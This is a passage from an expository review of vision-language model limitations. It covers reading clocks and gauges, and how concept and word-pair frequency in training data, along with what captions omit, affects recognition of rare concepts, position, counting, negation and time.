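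The rise from 13.3% to 50.6% exaggerates the progress between those dates, because the test conditions and the selection of models both changed. On a later ClockBench leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 18.9%, and two other 2025 models, GPT-5 Chat and Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct, score 32.8% and 39.4%. The improvement from the best of these scores to 66.7% is still large, but it is about half the improvement measured from the launch figure.

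Models from the same period can differ greatly at reading clocks. In the chart from Stanford HAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 32.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 8.9%. The same chapter lists their scores on MMMU, which uses college-level questions, as 88.2% and 83.9%. A customer who compared only the MMMU scores would not expect such a large gap on clocks.

Scores also rose abruptly within one company's models, from 15.0% for GPT-5.2 High to 50.6% for GPT-5.4 High. OpenAI's newer model may be better at locating lines and marks in general, or it may have had more training on clocks. Illingworth favours a version of the second explanation, arguing that the gap closed because clocks became a benchmark and anyone can generate labelled examples of them. ClockBench scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, but a similar jump on unfamiliar gauges would be evidence for the first.

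More reasoning does not reliably help here either. On the ClockBench leaderboard, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B scores 14.4%, 25 points below the Instruct version, and GPT-5 High scores 11.1%, well below GPT-5 Chat. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues found a related pattern on a broader set of elementary tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

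### The same reading under different conditions

A person who can read a gauge can usually still read it from a slight angle or in different light. In *State Beyond Appearance*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can do the same. They generated images of clocks and half-circle gauges, varying the appearance while keeping the reading fixed. The "clean" images vary only mildly, while the hardest set combines a changed camera position with changes in lighting, reflections and blur. The last row of the table shows a model that the researchers trained on dials.

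| Model | Clock, clean | Clock, altered | Gauge, clean | Gauge, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 20.1% | 16.1% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3% | 3.1% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.4% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, dial training | 37.4% | 20.0% | 26.2% | 18.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost half its accuracy on clocks and more than a third on gauges. Glare and steep angles also make dials harder for people to read, so some drop would be compatible with a general skill.

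Molmo2-8B, a small open model, read three times as many clean clocks as Gemini 3.1 Pro but fewer gauges. If a single dial-reading skill explained its lead on clocks, it should have led on gauges too. The developers of its predecessor, Molmo, had created a synthetic dataset for clock reading, and Molmo2 probably benefited from similar training.

The very low clock scores partly reflect strict marking, since only the exact time counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was within one minute on 22.0% of clean clocks and within five minutes on 41.0%. But its average error was 63 minutes, so the other 59% of its answers were off by more than an hour and a half on average. Errors that large could come from confusing the hour and minute hands, misreading the hour or giving a default answer, but not from slightly imprecise interpolation.

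Hu and colleagues also examined the vectors inside Qwen3-VL-4B and concluded that the model organises dial images more by appearance than by reading. The vectors grouped only weakly by reading, with a silhouette score of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups. However, in 77% of cases the image with the most similar vector showed the same reading, so the vectors did contain a good deal of information about the pointer's position.

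### Instruments in industrial use

MeasureBench excludes blurred and obstructed photographs, whereas *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,922 tasks built from real industrial monitoring images, including some of dirty, badly lit and partly hidden instruments. Its eight categories include digital indicators, pressure gauges, oil temperature gauges, oil level gauges and leakage-current meters. Some images contain several instruments, and some questions have no answer because the necessary part is missing or hidden.

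The best of 24 models gave both the correct value and the correct unit for 25.7% of answerable tasks. Most models again did much better on units than on values. Accuracy also varied by category, and unit scores were generally highest for instruments with clear structure or explicit text. On oil level gauges, where the reader has to find the surface of a liquid, many models answered with irrelevant nearby text, such as "STOP". They seem to have defaulted to reading text instead of judging the liquid's position.

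Shen and colleagues labelled the conditions that could explain each error. Among wrong values, 37.1% came from images with several problems at once, 20.7% from images taken at an awkward angle and 18.3% from images with partial obstruction. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how much each condition raises the error rate. If a fifth of all images were taken at an awkward angle, for example, the angle might make no difference. Controlled images, in which only the angle or lighting changes, are better evidence of those effects.

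### Training on synthetic dials

Because a program can draw a dial for any value, developers can generate as many labelled examples as they want. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* describes two ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,900 new images, 100 for each of the paper's 39 synthetic instrument designs. In reinforcement learning, 90% of the reward depended on a correct reading and 10% on the format of the answer. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce correct answers, either alone or with a written explanation.

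| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 14.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 19.7% |
| Supervised, answers only | 29.7% | 12.5% |
| Supervised, with explanations | 21.7% | 8.8% |

Reinforcement learning added 24.3 points on new images of the designs used in training but only 5.1 points on photographs. Supervised training also improved scores on synthetic images but made the model worse on photographs, so the choice of training method affects how far a skill extends beyond the training examples. The instruments with the largest gains were mostly simple ones, such as dials with a single needle and linear scales with few marks.

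Part of the gain on photographs could come from learning to avoid overused answers such as 10:10 and round numbers, which would raise accuracy without making the model much better at finding pointers. The paper also does not fully use its data to test generalisation. The synthetic data covered only 16 instrument types, so at least ten of the 26 photographed types had no synthetic counterpart. Separate results for those types would show whether the skill transferred to instruments missing from the added training.

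A clock-reading experiment described by Stanford HAI had a similar result. Fu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 5,000 synthetic clocks, and the models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Older computer-vision systems can also generalise narrowly. BAAI's team tested two that were built specifically for gauges. Both worked on their original test images, but on photographs of dials from MeasureBench, one found the correct value in 11.9% of cases and the other in 4.2%.

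Hu and colleagues obtained a much larger improvement with more data and a different method. They first trained the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B on 400,000 sets of three synthetic images. Two images in each set showed the same reading under different conditions, and the third showed a different reading. Training pulled the vectors of the matching pair together and pushed the third away, by a distance that depended on how different the readings were. They then trained the model on 200,000 synthetic examples with step-by-step explanations. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 1,273 real photographs of dials, with partial reward for answers close to the correct value.

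Training raised accuracy on altered images from 2.0% to 20.0% for clocks and from 1.0% to 18.4% for gauges. The trained model still lost almost half its accuracy on clocks when the view and lighting changed. On the dial photographs in MeasureBench, its accuracy rose from 12.0% to 28.5%, close to the 31.5% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The improvement did not extend to photographs of linear scales, where accuracy fell from 11.9% to 10.4%, even though reading a ruler requires the same estimate between two marks. Accuracy on the unfamiliar synthetic dials in MeasureBench rose by only 3.0 points, compared with 16.5 on photographs of dials. A general improvement in dial reading should have helped with both.

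The 1,273 real photographs may explain the difference, since they let the model practice on dials that look like those in the MeasureBench photographs. Both collections drew on online images, so some pictures could appear in both. Hu and colleagues measured each training stage's contribution only on their own synthetic images, where the final stage had no effect by itself but added 9.0 points on clocks and 6.3 on gauges after the first two stages. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain on real dials came from the synthetic images.

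## How often a thing, or a pair of things, appears in the training data

The local-skills hypothesis predicts that a model will be more accurate in categories that its training data covers better. Researchers cannot check this directly with tests of scripts and instruments, because most VLM developers do not publish how many Khmer pages or ammeters their training data contained. But many CLIP models were trained on public collections of captioned images, where researchers can count how often a category appears.

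### Counting concepts in captions and images

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often concepts appear in training data, and most later work builds on their count. They studied ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text. The models were trained on five public datasets, ranging from about 3 million image-caption pairs to 400 million in LAION-400M. "Zero-shot" means testing a model on a task without training it further for that task.

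The team took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests. Most were things, such as a goldfish or an abbey, and some were actions, such as brushing teeth. To count how often a concept appeared, software reduced the words of every caption to their dictionary forms and listed the captions that mentioned the concept. An image-tagging model then searched the pictures for it. The final count included only caption-picture pairs in which both the caption and the picture contained the concept.

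This strict rule matters because captions often do not match their pictures. The caption and picture shared none of the concepts in 5.3% of the pairs in LAION-400M and in 36.5% of those in a set of Flickr photographs.

More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset. Correlations between concept frequencies in different pairs of datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, although the creators had collected and filtered their data differently.

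### Each equal gain takes ten times the data

For each CLIP model, Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts of similar frequency and averaged the model's accuracy within each group. On a logarithmic frequency scale, the averages lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training pairs that contain the concept, and $b$ is the number of percentage points that accuracy rises when $f$ grows tenfold. With invented values of 10 for both $a$ and $b$, the formula gives:

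| Training pairs with the concept | Accuracy | Extra pairs needed for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

Doubling the data for a concept would add only about 3 points, since $\log_{10} 2$ is 0.30. The line cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and some of the measured curves dip slightly at the highest frequencies. The same pattern appeared when models searched for an image from its caption, and in quality scores for generated images.

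Udandarao and colleagues conclude that models need exponentially more data for linear gains. But they compare different concepts within one model rather than tracking one concept as its data grows. They therefore assume that a rare concept would reach the accuracy of a common one if it had as many images.

The straight line also does not show whether accuracy jumps at some threshold, which the script results left open. Suppose that each concept switches from always wrong to always right at its own threshold, and that each tenfold increase in data takes another tenth of the concepts past theirs. The group averages would then rise by exactly 10 points per tenfold increase, as in the table, although no single concept improved gradually. Accuracy on each script could likewise change abruptly even if the average rises smoothly.

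### Let It Wag!

The same team tested rare concepts directly with Let It Wag!, a test built from 290 of the least frequent concepts in the datasets, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It contains 130,000 web images, spread evenly over the concepts. The team removed duplicates and checked the labels by hand.

All 40 CLIP models that the team tested did worse on these images than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, by up to 20 percentage points. Some of the models came from OpenAI and Google, whose training data is not public. The number of possible answers does not explain the gap, since a random guess is more likely to be right among 290 names than among 1,000. The kind of answer might explain it, because some of the rare concepts could be hard to recognise however many photographs a model had seen. A wormsnake, for example, differs from other small brown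 snakes in fine details.

The gap between ImageNet and Let It Wag! scores was smaller for larger models. Among these, each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 additional points on Let It Wag!, so the penalty for rarity varies between models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### How often two things appear together

A model may know two things well and still have rarely met them in one picture. The frequency of the pair alone is a poor measure of this, because pairs of rare things are nearly always rare. Researchers therefore use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

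$$\mathrm{pmi}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

In an invented set of a million captions, 20,000 mention a dog, 1,000 a leash and 1,000 a blender. If the words appeared independently, 20 captions would mention both a dog and a leash, and 20 would mention both a dog and a blender. If 400 captions mention a dog and a leash, the ratio of actual to expected captions is 20, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI), the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 3.0. If two captions mention a dog and a blender, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is −2.3. Leashes and blenders are equally common in this set, so the difference in PMI comes only from how often each is mentioned with a dog.

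In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M. They kept only the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times, since PMI can be very high for two words that occur together in only a few captions.

They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from an ImageNet class with a second thing, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the class. Accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.97. It was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. This gap shrank only from 14.8 points in the smallest of four CLIP model sizes to 13.4 in the largest.

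PMI predicts CLIP's average accuracy over thousands of images very well, but it is a weak predictor of whether CLIP will recognise the broom in one particular picture. CLIP gets each image either right or wrong, so a correlation of 0.97 can only describe averages over groups of images. If PMI values roughly follow a bell curve, a 14-point gap implies a correlation below 0.1 for single images.

Qu and Xie created the images with a generator that had itself learned from captioned pictures, and it may draw unusual pairs badly. To reduce this problem, their second experiment used real ImageNet photographs and pasted a small picture of another thing into each, covering at most a tenth of the image. The correlation between PMI and accuracy fell to 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points. A badly drawn or intrinsically difficult object cannot explain the gap, because the main object always came from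 an ordinary photograph.

An object pasted into a picture might make the main object harder for CLIP to recognize if the two rarely appear together, or easier if they often do. CLIP learned to match pictures to whole captions, and a leash in a picture is good evidence that the caption mentions a dog. In either case, CLIP's answer about one object depends on what usually appears with it.

Further training on the edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs. It made almost no difference on the generated images, although both tests involve the same kind of unusual pairing.

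### From CLIP to VLMs

Qu and Xie also tested a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open VLM that uses CLIP as its vision encoder. They trained this version with an encoder that had been trained on LAION-400M. They scored each question by the average PMI of the word pairs in its text and correct answer.

| Test | Correlation between PMI and accuracy | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, generated pairs | 0.97 | 14 points |
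| CLIP, pasted objects | 0.75 | 10 points |
| LLaVA, TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 0.70 | 15 points |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 (open questions about photographs) | 0.62 | 15 points |

The correlations are weaker in the VLM than in CLIP, but the gaps between usual and unusual combinations are just as large.

Qu and Xie attribute the effect to the vision encoder, but their experiment cannot separate the encoder's role from the language model's, because the PMI of a question includes the correct answer. When asked who is wearing glasses, a language model can guess a word that often goes with glasses without using the picture. OpenAI trained its own CLIP encoder on other data, yet PMI from LAION-400M predicted LLaVA's results slightly better with that encoder than with the LAION one (correlations of 0.76 and 0.73). If the particular pairs that the encoder had seen determined the results, the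 prediction should have worked best for the LAION encoder. The counts may instead capture associations that are common across the web, in both text and pictures.

### Combinations that were absent from training

A PMI effect shows that unusual combinations are harder, but not that models fail on combinations absent from their training data. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied such combinations using two standard collections of captioned photographs. For each CLIP model, they selected the examples whose objects had all appeared in the model's training data but never all together.

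The CLIP models found the right photograph for a caption almost as often when the combination was new as when it was familiar. In the other direction, from photograph to caption, they did slightly worse on new combinations. Success on a new combination of $n$ objects followed the geometric mean of their separate frequencies:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = (f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_n)^{1/n}$$

If one object has 1,000,000 training examples and another has 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, the same as for two objects with 10,000 examples each. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the objects' log frequencies, so the formula extends the log-linear trend to combinations. Multiplying the number of examples of either object by ten raises the mean by the same amount, but this takes 900 new examples of the rare object and 9 million of the common one. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore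 recommend balancing how often objects occur in training data.

A pure version of the local-skills hypothesis, with a separate skill for every combination, would not predict this generalisation, though the generalisation is modest. To find a picture of a dog and a blender, a model can look for each object separately and pick the picture that scores well on both. Wiedemer and colleagues chose the geometric mean with this kind of search in mind. The test does not require the model to work out which object is on top of the other or which one is red, and they expect cases that do to be less predictable.

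The "new" combinations of objects were less novel than they sound. A photograph with five objects counted as new if no training pair contained all five, even if every group of four had appeared together. An object in a training picture counted as present only if the caption also mentioned it, so a dog next to an unmentioned bench did not count as a dog with a bench. Between 89% and 98% of the examples in the photograph-to-caption test qualified as new, which suggests that the definition is easy to meet.

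The results for actions are much less favourable. In *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, Guo and Wray (2026) studied a model that matches first-person videos with captions. They counted the verbs, nouns and verb-noun pairs in its training data and tested it on kitchen videos. When the model searched for videos that fit a caption, its ranking score was 24.3 out of 100 for pairs in the training data, such as "cut onion". The score was 14.9 for new pairs whose words had both appeared separately, and 15.0 for captions with a verb or noun that had not appeared. Training on both words separately gave no visible advantage over training without one of them, although only 307 examples contained a word missing from the training data.

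The results probably differ from those of Wiedemer and colleagues because the models had to combine different kinds of things. A dog looks much the same next to a bench as next to a blender, whereas opening a jar and opening a door involve different movements. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) makes a similar distinction between colours and time: black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, but a scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam". Models seem to recombine what they have learned when each part looks the same in a new combination. When a part's appearance changes, the skill seems to stay tied to the combination in which it was learned. The comparison of scores also does not rule out that the new kitchen actions were odder or harder to see than the familiar ones.

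Within the familiar pairs, Guo and Wray tested whether a pair's frequency mattered beyond the frequencies of its words, and it did on all four of their measures. On the measure with the clearest effect, verb and noun frequencies explained 7.3% of the variation between pairs, and adding the pair's frequency raised this to 20.3%. On the measure with the weakest effect, the figure rose from 1.2% to 2.5%. These percentages are for individual pairs, not group averages, and even the highest leaves almost four fifths of the variation unexplained.

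Familiarity can also raise a score without improving the system's understanding of the action. Guo and Wray trained a version of the system that adjusts each caption's score according to how common its words and their combination were in training. Adding this adjustment raised the score for matching captions to videos from 32.9 to 33.7, but lowered it from 26.1 to 24.5 on new combinations. The margin by which the system scored "cut onion" above "cut tomato" or "wash onion" hardly changed. A benchmark made up mostly of common actions would still show an improvement.

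A removal experiment gives some evidence that a model can share information between categories. *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (Ahammed, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used labelled photographs of birds. A feature can be common overall in these photographs but rare within one species, and 54% of the possible pairings of species and feature have no training example. The researchers removed the examples of chosen pairings but kept other examples of the same species and of the same feature. They used a model designed to share information between pairings and tested how well its internal vectors represented the features. It scored 0.679 with all the examples and 0.682 with no examples of the chosen pairings.

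Direct examples of those pairings were evidently unnecessary. The experiment used a small specialised dataset and an image encoder already trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, so it does not show that a web-trained VLM would perform equally well.

### Common and rare emotions

Researchers usually have to use a proxy for how often something appears in a current VLM's training data. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, used the frequency of emotion words in Google Books. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on 495 video clips of faces, 45 for each of 11 emotions.

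The score for an emotion rose with the frequency of its English name, with a correlation of 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.60 for happiness, 0.26 for disappointment and 0.09 for helplessness. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.54, 0.07 and 0 for the same three emotions.

With only 11 emotions, a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9. The two models' scores also correlated with each other at 0.82, about as strongly as with word frequency, as we would expect if some emotions were harder to see. Helplessness may be hard for people to see too, and the people who label the clips may disagree about it more often than about happiness.

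Agarwal and colleagues argue that visual similarity alone does not explain these errors, because two emotions that merely look alike should be confused both ways. The models often labelled disappointment as sadness but almost never the reverse. This asymmetry shows that the models are biased towards common labels, but not where the bias came from. A model with low confidence may default to the broader word because disappointment is a kind of sadness.

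Two specialised video classifiers had the same weakness, although they had not learned from web captions. One scored 0.70 for happiness and 0.18 for contempt. Both had learned from clips in which contempt was rare, so the weakness could come from that imbalance or from contempt being harder to recognise.

When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 clips with equal numbers for every emotion, its results on rare emotions improved. The clips therefore contained usable signs of those emotions, and difficulty was only part of the problem. The extra training both provided new examples and discouraged the overuse of common labels, and the result does not show how much each contributed.

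Actual caption counts give the proxy some support. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports that two CLIP models trained on LAION-400M did better on animals and objects, which captions mention often, than on emotions and personal traits, which captions mention less often.

### Concepts that newer encoders still miss

Newer encoders were trained on far more data than the CLIP models of 2021, so some of the long tail may now be familiar to them. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that are still "out of distribution" (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. Their OODConceptBench test covers 560 concepts in seven categories, including fictional things, culturally specific things, fine textures, unusual viewpoints and objects whose written label contradicts their appearance.

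The 37 models in the study are CLIP-type encoders released between 2021 and 2025, not VLMs that answer in text. An encoder counts as recognising a concept if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeds a threshold. Luo and colleagues set each encoder's threshold so that only about 5% of 2,000 ordinary images exceeded it for any of the names. The full set has 30,752 images, and a harder subset has 14,285.

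| Release year of the encoders | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 61.6% | 73.6% | 62.9% | 74.6% | 72.5% |
| Harder subset | 22.8% | 48.4% | 41.1% | 51.4% | 52.4% |

On the harder subset, the average over all encoders was 24.6% for fine details and textures and 68.9% for synthetic and fictional things. Encoders can evidently do well on things that don't exist in the real world if those things look distinctive. On the full set, the 2025 encoders scored higher than those of 2021 in six categories but 11.6 points lower on culturally specific concepts.

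The yearly averages are a poor guide to progress because each year contains different model families. All four encoders from 2025 are versions of SigLIP-2, the type that Qwen3-VL starts from, while the 2023 average includes an encoder that recognised only 1.3% of the full set. Comparisons within a family are more informative. In the MetaCLIP family, broader training data made many more concepts recognisable. The better of two encoders trained on 400 million pairs recognised 68.9% of the full set and 44.6% of the harder subset, while an encoder of the same size trained on a much larger web collection recognised 79.0% and 58.3%.

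The harder subset has a flaw that matters for all research into rare things. Luo and colleagues built it from images that one of OpenAI's 2021 encoders matched poorly with their assigned names. This puts OpenAI's encoders from that year at a disadvantage and exaggerates later progress. This method also tends to select images with wrong names, because any encoder will give a low score to an image that does not show the named concept, and a good encoder should. The manual check before selection removed unusable files but kept the names from the original web search or image generation.

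OODConceptBench includes no counts of training data, so it can identify unfamiliar concepts but cannot show that rarity made them unfamiliar.

### Whether rarity causes the failures

Rare things may be harder to recognise than common ones, and caption writers may misname them more often. Either would link frequency to accuracy even if frequency itself had no effect. Comparisons between different concepts, including the original log-linear trend, Let It Wag! and the emotion study, cannot rule this out. Let It Wag! has hand-checked labels, which guard against errors in the test but not against wrong captions in the training data.

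Repeating the analysis on more web datasets does not help much either, because the same concepts are rare in all of them. In one of two other controls, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million and trained a new CLIP model on the rest. Its accuracy dropped considerably, but the log-linear trend remained, so near-copies of test images do not explain the trend. The difficulty of the concepts could still explain it, because removing these pairs does not make a difficult concept easier.

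The trend also appeared in models trained only on 30 million computer-generated images with generated captions. The dataset's creators chose a different mix of concepts, so a concept's rarity on the web was less closely tied to its rarity in training. This partly answers the difficulty objection. A full answer would require comparing results for the same concept across both datasets to see whether the model trained on more examples of it does better.

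The best evidence on the effect of frequency comes from changing it deliberately. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes DynamiCS, a method that increases how often a CLIP-type model sees rare concepts during training on LAION-400M. The model beat a standard one on the rarer ImageNet classes after seeing half as many training samples, and it lost very little on the common classes. The classes and test images stayed the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gain. Because the method repeats whole clusters of related images, the result does not show how much of each class's gain came from its own examples and how much from similar ones.

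Experiments with text also indicate that how often a fact appears in the training data affects whether a model learns it, but does not fully determine it. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact to a language model's training data usually helped the model learn it, and removing them usually hindered it. However, the model still failed to learn some facts after documents were added, and still learned others after documents were removed.

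Researchers cannot repeat such experiments on closed models, so they have to estimate the frequencies. Public web data is a reasonable guide to the extent that all developers draw on the same web, as the LLaVA results with OpenAI's encoder suggest. But developers also reshape what they collect. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes sampling prominent entities more heavily, which would make rare entities an even smaller share of that model's training data than they are of the web.

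Word counts add another error because a common word can name an unfamiliar concept. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models learn writing criteria, found that models were late to learn "active voice" from its name alone, although both words are very common. The emotion study has a similar problem with the label "neutral", which in books often describes countries, colours or chemicals.

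## What captions and training mixtures leave out

Captions name some things far more often than others and omit most of what a photograph shows, so a property can be visible in millions of training images but almost never appear in their captions.

### Why people leave out the obvious

Someone posting a photograph of 37 people standing behind a playing field before a match might caption it "at the game today!" (an example adapted from *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*). The caption omits the number of people, their position behind the field, the absence of players and the fact that play has not started. Viewers can see these details in the picture, so the person posting it doesn't write them down. A model trained on the picture and its caption therefore gets no text describing them.

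How often people write about something does not reflect how often it occurs, a mismatch researchers call reporting bias. In *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research*, Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues (2015) roughly estimated its size from 500 densely labelled photographs. The photographs contained about eight main objects on average, and a typical caption mentioned 2.7 of them. *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023) notes that the bias can affect captions from the web, paid annotators and language models.

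Reporting bias differs from the rarity of a thing itself. If a dataset has $N$ image-caption pairs, a share $v$ of the images shows a property, and a share $m$ of those images has a caption that states it, the number of useful pairs is

$$n = N \times v \times m$$

A tropical kingbird has a low $v$ because few photographs show one. Left and right have a high $v$, because most photographs of two objects show one to the left of the other, but their $m$ is close to zero. Collecting more ordinary captions increases $N$ but does not change $m$.

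### Four kinds of missing information

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* draws on pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people say. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers cooperate by giving as much information as the listener needs and no more, and by being relevant, clear and truthful. The paper uses principles like these to predict that captions will rarely contain four kinds of information.

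Most people would caption a picture "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because the position is a detail nobody asked for and it is unclear whose left is meant. They write "a group of cats" rather than "six cats" because counting takes effort and the exact number seldom matters. They have no reason to mention that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots. And someone who photographs a boy throwing a ball does not add that the ball will fall.

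To test these predictions, the researchers searched captions and training data for keywords such as "left of", "under", "two", "not" and "before". Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25". The team therefore checked 100 matches for each kind of information in each dataset by hand and estimated the share of all texts that really described something visible in the image:

| Dataset | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
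|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid workers) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Training data of LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Training data of Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The short keyword lists included "not" but neither "no" nor "without", and "under" but neither "above" nor "behind", so the true shares are probably higher. Even so, ordinary visual words are much more common. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

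The language model GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data. It was instructed to include counts and relative positions, but many of its statements were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right.

In a dataset of two billion captions, 0.1% is still two million captions about position, far more than most of the rare concepts in the frequency studies had. Scarcity alone therefore does not fully explain why a model cannot tell left from right.

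### Scores as models and data grow

The researchers then tested models on four multiple-choice tasks. In the position test, the model chooses whether one household object is on, under, left of or right of another. The 412 photographs come from *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023). The counting test has 507 images with two to ten objects. In the negation test, the model chooses which of four attributes an object does not have, and in the time test, it chooses whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event. Human annotators scored an estimated 100% on all four tasks.

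| Model | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, with translated captions | 27.4% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 51.5% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (much larger) | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.6% | 47.3% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
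| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. CLIP's negation scores are below chance because it ignores the word "not". Three of the four options name an attribute the object has, so a model that ignores "not" picks one of those. It gives the correct answer only when it fails to recognise the attributes, so better recognition lowers its score.

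To study scale, the team compared 32 CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. Error rates for object recognition on ImageNet fall steeply as models and data grow, but error rates on position and time did not fall, and the error rate on negation fell very slightly, to about 87%. Counting improved, but if the fitted trend holds, matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

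If the share of captions about position is the same in all three datasets, the largest has 25 times as many such captions as the smallest. The log-linear trend for objects would predict a clear gain from that increase, but there was none. This is the paper's best evidence that position poses a different problem from rare birds.

The evidence on languages is weaker. Speakers of different languages notice different things, so captions in other languages might fill the gaps in English ones. The researchers tested a CLIP model whose training data included web captions translated into English. It did worse on three tasks than a model trained only on LAION's English captions, and slightly better on negation. They concluded that speakers of all languages omit this information, but they did not count how often the translated captions stated positions or numbers. Omission also cannot easily explain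 a 20-point drop in counting. One possible reason is that the counting images come from LAION, which may have favoured the model trained only on LAION's captions.

How a language expresses negation may matter too. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for correcting negation errors in seven languages. The method substantially improved performance in several of them, particularly English, Greek, Spanish and Tagalog, but its effect varied with the type of language.

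### Asking people for the missing information

If people omit positions and numbers because nobody asked for them, a request should be enough to bring them back. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* tested this with 100 photographs from COCO. Paid participants captioned the same photographs under one of four sets of instructions. Three came from existing projects: COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the caption collection for Molmo. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind:

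| Information in the caption | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The images were identical, so the differences come from the instructions. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions ask for counts and positions, and people given them supplied more of both but hardly ever mentioned time. COCO's instructions tell people not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture, which partly explains why its captions rarely mention time.

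Longer captions did not solve the problem. When the researchers kept COCO's instructions and required captions to be at least 50 words long, the share with positions or numbers roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions contained a negation or a reference to time.

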